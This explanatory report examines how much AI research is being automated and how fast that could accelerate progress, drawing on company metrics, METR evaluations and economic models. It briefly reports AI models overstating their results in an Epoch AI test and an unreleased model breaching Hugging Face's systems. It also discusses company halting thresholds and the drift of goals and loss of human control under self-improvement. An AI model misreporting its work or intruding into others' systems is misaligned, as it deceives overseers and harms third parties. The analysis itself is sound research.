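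"Recursive self-improvement" has a similar problem. The METR researchers found that everyone uses it for some kind of feedback in which better models help make better models, but people disagree about how much feedback the term requires. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply it to any such feedback. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to keep the growth rate rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for AI that develops its successor fully autonomously.

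A process can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A company whose researchers still chose every project could see progress accelerate month after month, which would satisfy Lambert's definition but not Anthropic's. A fully autonomous system whose improvements kept shrinking would satisfy Anthropic's but not Lambert's. The METR researchers therefore decided not to use the phrase as a technical term, although it is in the title of their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

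In June 2026 Clark distinguished two versions of recursive self-improvement: a "maximalist" one, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies begin to see a compounding speedup in their own productivity. Anthropic describes a possible future much like the prosaic version, in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results, and says this is probably where things are heading. A headline saying that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore be roughly true in the prosaic sense and false in the maximalist one. A company that became four times as productive once and then stayed there wouldn't meet even the prosaic definition, because its speedup wouldn't be compounding.

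Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* for returning to the term's original meaning. According to Lermen, Yudkowsky was writing in 2008 about an AI that rewrites the program it is running on. Such a system might detect that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. Today's models have no special insight into how they work. A model might detect that its memory is inadequate but be no better able than its developers to work out a fix, so, like human researchers, it would have to collect better data, adjust settings and see whether the scores improve.

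Lermen thinks the distinction affects both speed and safety. An AI that understood and edited itself could improve very quickly, and it might be able to preserve its goals while doing so. An AI that trains a successor has to solve the same problem its makers had, how to give a new system the right goals, and each generation could drift further from the original ones. He still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and people to lose control eventually in either case. He objects to people applying conclusions from Yudkowsky's old scenario to a process that works differently.

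This is essentially Drexler's distinction between a self-transforming machine and automated research, with the more famous label attached to the machine. The distinction is useful for reading old arguments about AI, but the boundary is not very sharp. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* proposes calling the two processes "hard" and "easy". In the hard version, an AI changes its own design while keeping all its memories and goals. One reply called the difference a continuum, since a coding tool that writes most of its own updates is already part of an incomplete self-improvement loop.

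The post also claims that hard self-improvement carries no danger of misaligned goals, but this is true only because the author defined hard self-improvement as keeping the goals unchanged. The difficult question is whether a real system could rewrite itself without changing its goals.

### Definitions in company policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. A definition can also determine whether the company has to stop work.

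OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold at full automation of AI research, which it equates with recursive self-improvement. A model could reach the threshold by being a superhuman research-scientist agent or by speeding up progress fivefold for several months. At that speed, a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, would take a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, because new abilities and risks might appear faster than its staff could find them.

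At five times the 2024 pace, a year's worth of progress takes about ten weeks. OpenAI's test doesn't require each gain to speed up the next, so a single jump to that pace would meet it if the pace lasted.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that the threshold comes too late and that nobody can measure it. OpenAI hasn't said what counts as a generation of improvement or how long "several months" is. The critique estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the speed test was met. At a steady fivefold pace, that would take a little over seven months, whereas three months would produce only 15 months' worth. Both periods could reasonably count as "several months".

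The critique also objects that OpenAI judges itself. In the safety report for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators. The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body judge whether it has. That threshold would be clearer, but it may be hard to measure. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A time horizon also measures what a model can do, and a company could have a very capable model without making progress five times faster.

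According to the same critique, Anthropic used a twofold threshold instead of a fivefold one. A lower threshold gives an earlier but less certain warning. Spending on chips can also speed up progress, so a company that wants to know whether automated research has doubled the pace has to estimate how fast progress would have been without the automation.

In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, the lower of its two thresholds. Astra was the first of its publicly released models to do so, and its companion model Sol did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the decision and credits OpenAI for admitting it. The High threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant, which is far from replacing the researchers, and a model could meet it well before it reached Cotra's adequacy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*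 (2026) lists tests for the High threshold in self-improvement but no separate set for the Critical one, although it lists both for biology.

OpenAI may soon change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical labels in November. A Critical rating does not necessarily prevent a model's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, rated an earlier Astra model Critical for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

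OpenAI has public goals for automated research as well as limits on it. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI judged the intern goal by its own metrics, and "less supervision" could still involve a lot of human work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes recursive self-improvement at OpenAI as AI helping to develop AI while humans still set priorities and assess results, which is much weaker than the full automation in the company's own framework.

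### What the plainer words leave out

The word "automation" can mislead in the other direction, because in most industries it means making the same product with fewer people. The cars made by a welding robot don't help build a better welding robot. In AI research, the product can help make the next one. Drexler and Karnofsky both said this explicitly, but it is easy to miss when people quote only the share of work that machines do.

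Calling the process automation also obscures where it could end. Forethought argues that ASARA could lead to dramatically more advanced AI within months, even with no new chips, but replacing remote workers sounds like a staffing decision. In an online discussion of PASTA, one commenter objected to "automation" because it suggests something mindless, an odd description of a system that does original science.

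Lists of tasks also go out of date. Anthropic found that once its models were producing much more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Someone who measured automation with a 2024 task list, weighted by the hours people spent on each task then, could keep reporting impressive progress while largely missing this bottleneck.

Nobody will run some of the cleanest tests, such as sending all of a company's researchers home to see whether progress stops. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy without anyone being able to tell, because nobody would bother to hand research over to machines that could only just manage it. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, much of it from the companies. The METR researchers say the companies released a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026, and their paper lists what else they would like to see.

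## How much AI research is automated now

Most of the published numbers on automated AI research come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they are measuring and decide for themselves what to count.

### What the companies count

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits at the start of 2025, before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. For this figure, Anthropic counts only the merged lines it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that includes short scripts and experimental code. The stricter count probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the remaining code.

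The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. In March the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

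Lines of code are a poor measure of how much supervision the work needed. According to Anthropic, the share of research work completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. About three-quarters of the work still needed closer supervision, and "high-level" supervision is harder to define than a merged line of code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all day and fails adds far more to the total than one that solves the problem in ten minutes.

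The agents' work was also spread unevenly across the six phases of research that OpenAI sorted it into: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. OpenAI's staff also asked each other for less help. Posts in one of the main technical support channels declined, and fewer people came to several teams' help sessions. One team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

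OpenAI updated its measurements in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had explained in September that an AI classifier estimates the success rates, which leave out tasks with unclear outcomes. This exclusion probably removes much of the work that depends on judgement.

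The Decoder reported an episode from July in which GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, with a fairly underspecified prompt. Luna was the cheapest model in the family and not an improvement on Sol, so this was not a case of a model building a better successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the whole family below the company's High threshold for self-improvement.

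### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up factor

If Claude writes 80% of the code, people may be writing as much as before, with Claude adding four times that amount. Alternatively, the total may be unchanged, with people writing a fifth of it. The 80% figure fits both cases, and neither case shows whether models are improving faster.

Some of the extra work also has little to do with making better models. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes made the company's product more reliable but didn't add four years of AI research.

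Even when the code is useful, writing it is only part of a project. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time and agents make it eight times faster. Coding then takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project runs only about one and a half times as fast. The share of tasks automated can also overstate the speedup. If machines do nine tasks out of ten instantly, but the tenth used to take half the time, the project is only twice as fast.

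OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because as agents take over some tasks, those that are hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and hold up progress more. Its researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power to run them.

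### How long a task AI can finish

Outside tests avoid some of these problems because the company that made the model doesn't choose the tasks. METR's time horizons are the best known. METR collects software and research tasks, works out how long each takes a skilled person, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

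Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

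The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the task set it was using in January had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time too.

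The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Progressing from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between early 2024 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was in that period, but this can't explain the growth since then.

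A larger doubt is that the tests may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the software engineer Ramez Naam compares METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, he estimates that the test-based horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. He thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

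Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. Some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible, an objection he discusses himself. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any length. The OpenAI figures also suggest that length is not the main reason agents fail, because the success rate drops only from 46% to 35% when the tasks become about twice as long. At METR's standard of 50%, those figures imply a horizon of roughly two hours. That is still less than a tenth of 27 hours, so Naam is right that a manager can't use a time horizon to judge how long an agent can be left alone.

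### Tests of research itself

Three groups have tried to test research more directly, by giving agents a problem and letting them decide how to attack it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

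In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that human researchers had already studied but had not yet published on, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers reviewed the papers and rejected both. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the coauthors had also logged their predictions before the runs, which made it harder for them to choose an interpretation after seeing the results. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and reviewers who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer too harshly.

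Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models work on a research task without internet access. None found a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients like those already published. But the models differed a great deal in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. This gap between models of the same generation suggests that AI systems can acquire these skills, even if the weaker models don't yet have them.

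METR's November tests also included some tasks that required judgement. Its researchers asked models to design new tests of AI and then scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What AI does well and badly

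AI agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can quickly check each attempt. In an Anthropic test that fits this description almost perfectly, each new model gets code for training a small AI system and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training, but the comparison with a skilled person is fair.

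In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the high score only partly reflected progress on the problem itself.

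This pattern arises because post-training reinforces attempts that succeed, which is much easier when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found signs of accelerating progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Choosing a research question is among the hardest kinds of work to check, since it may take months to learn whether the question was a good one.

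This division has exceptions. A new training method has a measurable result, but the models in Epoch's test mostly failed to find one. Perhaps a score isn't enough when each attempt is expensive and the improvement requires a new idea. OpenAI's November figures don't fit the division well either. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, even though code is usually easier to check than most work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as good at watching tests and shaky at writing core code. The claim that "AI writes 80% of the code" therefore doesn't mean that coding is fully automated.

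Judgement does seem to be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so the rise is more informative than either figure alone, and the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

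### How much faster AI progress now runs

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of a speed-up factor. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

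The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

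Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration in AI progress becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. This estimate is much less certain than the doubling, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without its models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example because of gains from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

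Readers also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's public estimate was lower. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Both versions may be accurate, but the public one gives a rather different impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk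 Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

Other estimates were lower still. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that about six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.5 times or more. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, relied mainly on an estimate of the speedup at one company when it shortened its forecasts in November, so its update is poor evidence about the pace at other companies.

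OpenAI has released data on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text from its own codebase that they had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is seven times faster, because larger training runs reduce the error as well as better methods do, and there is no simple rule for turning a smaller error into a more useful model. The new trend also covers less than a year.

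| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, Anthropic | 8 times as much | 2024 |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output, Anthropic | about 4 times as much | working without AI |
| Rate at which prediction error falls, OpenAI | about 7 times as fast | 2022 to early 2026 |
| Pace of model improvement, METR's overall estimate for Anthropic | about 2 times as fast | March 2024 to October 2025 |
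| Growth in test scores, all developers | 1.4 times as fast | before October 2025 |

An eightfold rise in code is consistent with a doubling of the pace. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, the two would match exactly if coding had taken a little over half of the time and nothing else had changed. Such a match is probably a coincidence, since agents also help with debugging and analysis, and some of the extra code is worth little. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they were seeing "signs of life".

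## From more automated researchers to faster research

METR found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training by itself. Suppose it could, and a company let it. On the first day, the company would have far more researchers than the day before, but the automated ones would not have improved anything yet, so any gains from better AI building still better AI would come later. The added researchers alone should make the company's models improve faster, but much less than proportionally.

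### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce by counting tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a language model reads and writes. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens, or half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. Counting such a run as one researcher's working day gives

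10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or about 20 million researchers. The half-million figure could easily be ten times too high or too low, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ researchers in the thousands.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which in October 2025 estimated 7 million workers, with a range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, but GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for eight hours' worth of METR's software tasks. An older approach, which divides the company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do, so its 7 million digital workers could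 not have done the full jobs of 7 million people.

Chan and colleagues assume that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost much more. The half-million figure is how much the models wrote during the benchmark, not how much a model would have to write to match an expert's day of work. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part now used to serve customers. If expert-level AI cost ten times as much to run and research got a fifth of the capacity, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 400,000. That would still be far more than any AI company employs, so the conclusion that the workforce would be enormous is much safer than any particular number.

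### Duplicated work and shared blind spots

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do the same thing twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the output. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have still produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results.

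Economists usually represent this with an exponent, λ, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If nothing else changes, N times as much research labour makes progress N^λ times as fast. A thousand times as much labour therefore makes progress a thousand times as fast if λ is 1, about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and about eight times as fast if λ is 0.3.

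Historical estimates of λ don't help much here. Chan and colleagues average figures from three fields of AI research to get 1.40, which they use in their example of progress reaching ten times today's pace in about 17 months. Taken literally, this value means a thousand times the labour would produce about 16,000 times the progress, which is hard to believe for a workforce added suddenly. The figures come from a period when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been made possible by more chips. Chan and colleagues mention this problem and warn that such formulas may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

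Copies of one AI system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a problem needs an unusual idea, and each researcher has a 1% chance of thinking of it. A thousand researchers who think independently will almost certainly find it, but a thousand copies with the same blind spot may do no better than one. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, so copies of Claude Fable 5 could have this problem even if each were as smart as Einstein. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, since they can retrain a model much more easily than a person.

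In other ways, copies should be easier to organise than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, doesn't need years of education, can read all of the team's code and experiment records, and won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, although he thinks there will still be a limit at any given moment.

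Trammell proposes an experiment to find out how fast the returns fall. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They could see how large a group gets before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. A company with thousands of agents could do this fairly cheaply, and we would learn more about λ from it than from decades of publication records.

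### More, faster or better researchers

Twenty million researcher-equivalents could be 20 million copies that work at human speed or 500,000 copies that work forty times faster. The faster copies are usually better for research because they also speed up steps that must be done in order, whereas extra copies help only with steps that can be done at the same time.

In the AI 2027 scenario, once AI can do all AI research, a company uses a fifth of its computing power to run 200,000 copies at forty times human speed. That is equivalent to about 8 million workers, and it makes progress about 25 times faster. These figures come from a reader's summary in a reply to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Even in this scenario, which many people consider extreme, most of the extra labour adds little progress.

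The quality of researchers is harder to measure than their number. Tadepalli argues that if research labour were a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, automated researchers could contribute less than their headcount suggests if they are mediocre, or more if they are better than any person.

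Some people doubt that extra labour would help much, since researchers also need chips for their experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, respond by imagining companies with equal computing power but different staffs. They argue that anyone who thinks a company would make much less progress with fewer researchers and less time should also expect a company with a huge number of automated researchers to make much more. Chan and colleagues use a similar test, and think progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

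This does rule out the extreme view that chips alone set the pace, because then losing nine researchers in ten would not slow progress. But slowing researchers down has a larger effect than speeding them up by the same factor. Suppose a project's time is split equally between thinking and waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times more slowly, the project takes five and a half times as long. If they think ten times faster, it finishes only 1.8 times as fast, because the experiments still take the same time.

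### What the slowest tasks allow

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. Let s be the share of the original working time that nobody can speed up, and let the rest run k times faster. The whole project then runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s.

| Share of the work not sped up (s) | Highest possible speed-up (1/s) | Shortest time for a baseline year of progress | Speed-up if everything else runs 1,000 times faster |
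|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | six months | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | about five weeks | 9.9 |
| 2% | 50 | about a week | 48 |
| 1% | 100 | under four days | 91 |
| 0.27% | about 370 | about a day | 270 |

Making a year of progress in a day therefore requires s to be below 1/365, or about 0.27%. That is six and a half minutes of a forty-hour week, which one short meeting to choose the next experiments would use up. If the rest of the work ran a thousand times faster rather than instantly, the limit would be about four minutes. Compressing years of progress into months is much easier, because a tenth of the work could stay as slow as it is now.

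In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones builds bottlenecks like this into a general model of research, from cancer treatments to software. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. People who follow AI mostly hear about productivity, because benchmarks measure it. But if a tenth of the work still goes at its old speed, making the rest a thousand times faster instead of a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Automating part of the remaining tenth would help far more.

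Judgement may be the part of AI research that is hard to automate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a shortage of human labour could hold back progress if AI agents can help with only some parts of research, for example because they lack taste (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing).

Lambert thinks this will happen. In his Interconnects article, he calls machine-learning research "far messier" than forecasts like AI 2027 assume. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes start an expensive training run because of a vague feeling. He gives the example of a model called Tülu 3, which also got better at mathematics and reasoning because of a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions. He describes this as a lucky find, and doubts that a system trained to raise one narrow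 score would come across many like it. He also doubts that companies will let automated researchers freely spend billions of dollars' worth of computing power when chips are so scarce.

The reader who replied to Lambert pointed out that AI 2027 largely agrees that research is messy. It predicts that AI that can do all the coding would make progress only five times faster (the reader expected three), and that people without AI help would need about five more years to get from there to AI that can do the whole job. It predicts a 25-fold speed-up only once AI also matches the best researchers at the messy parts. The messiness of research is therefore a reason to expect full automation later, but it doesn't show that full automation would have little effect.

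Lambert's more specific prediction was that there would not be "an obvious acceleration". That looks weaker than it did in 2025, given METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic, though most of the messy work he described still needs people.

### Working around the slow tasks

A company can change s, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. If managers have to approve every experiment, the company could ask them to approve fifty at once. At Anthropic, where human review of code became a bottleneck, staff who no longer write code could do more of the reviewing. A company with spare chips could also replace some judgement with trial and error by running a hundred small experiments instead of asking an expert which one will work.

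How far this can go depends on how well one kind of research work can replace another. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and the ceiling is the one from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses a more general ceiling on the total amount of research, as a multiple of what people could do without AI:

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ)),

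where s is now the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose that share is a tenth. With σ at 0, the ceiling is 10. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370, and a company whose AI labour was worth a thousand times its human staff's would get about 200 times as much research done. Duplication would reduce that further. If λ were 0.5, progress would be about 14 times as fast.

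The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, the ceiling is about 760,000. He took his central value for σ from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, because nobody has measured how easily the tasks in AI research can replace one another. So the 0.27% figure is the right allowance for work that nobody can avoid or speed up, but it is too strict for tasks that humans merely still do.

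The human share can also keep shrinking. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI helps with research on software and chips as well as with ordinary production. The simplest version of the model has no bottlenecks of this kind, so more AI labour always produces more output, even if people still do half the tasks and never get faster. In that version, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to make growth explosive, meaning that output eventually heads towards infinity.

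They don't think the real economy is so flexible. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the work, explains that bottlenecks would cause "endogenous dampening", meaning that as AI workers became more plentiful, each extra one would add less, and growth would trail off. But they also find that automation can overcome this effect if machines take over new tasks fast enough. In Amdahl's law, each halving of s doubles the maximum speedup, so a company that keeps halving s need not stall.

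The result shows only that hard-to-automate tasks don't have to prevent explosive growth. It doesn't show that automation is moving fast enough for such growth to happen. Tadepalli tried to check this for AI research by using METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. It was shrinking fast enough in 85% of his simulations, each of which used a different combination of plausible values. This supports the case for an intelligence explosion, but the estimate assumes that a task's length is a good measure of how hard it is to automate. Chan and colleagues say there is no data yet on which tasks will stay difficult.

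### Why the change would probably be gradual

Ajeya Cotra's *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023) argues that the loop can begin before Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, when researchers delegate some of their work to the models they already have. Each task they hand over makes progress somewhat faster, so much of the speed-up has already happened by the time AI can do the last one. In AI 2027, for example, the pace is already five times the baseline when AI takes over coding, and full automation then multiplies it by another five, to 25 times the baseline.

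Tasks also pass to machines gradually. If the 26% of research work that Anthropic's models did with only high-level supervision in August had taken no time, and nothing else had changed, research would have run only 1.35 times as fast, less than METR's estimate of about two. The most likely explanation is that AI also speeds up work that people still supervise closely. Regulation or slow adoption could also keep people in their jobs for a while, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does.

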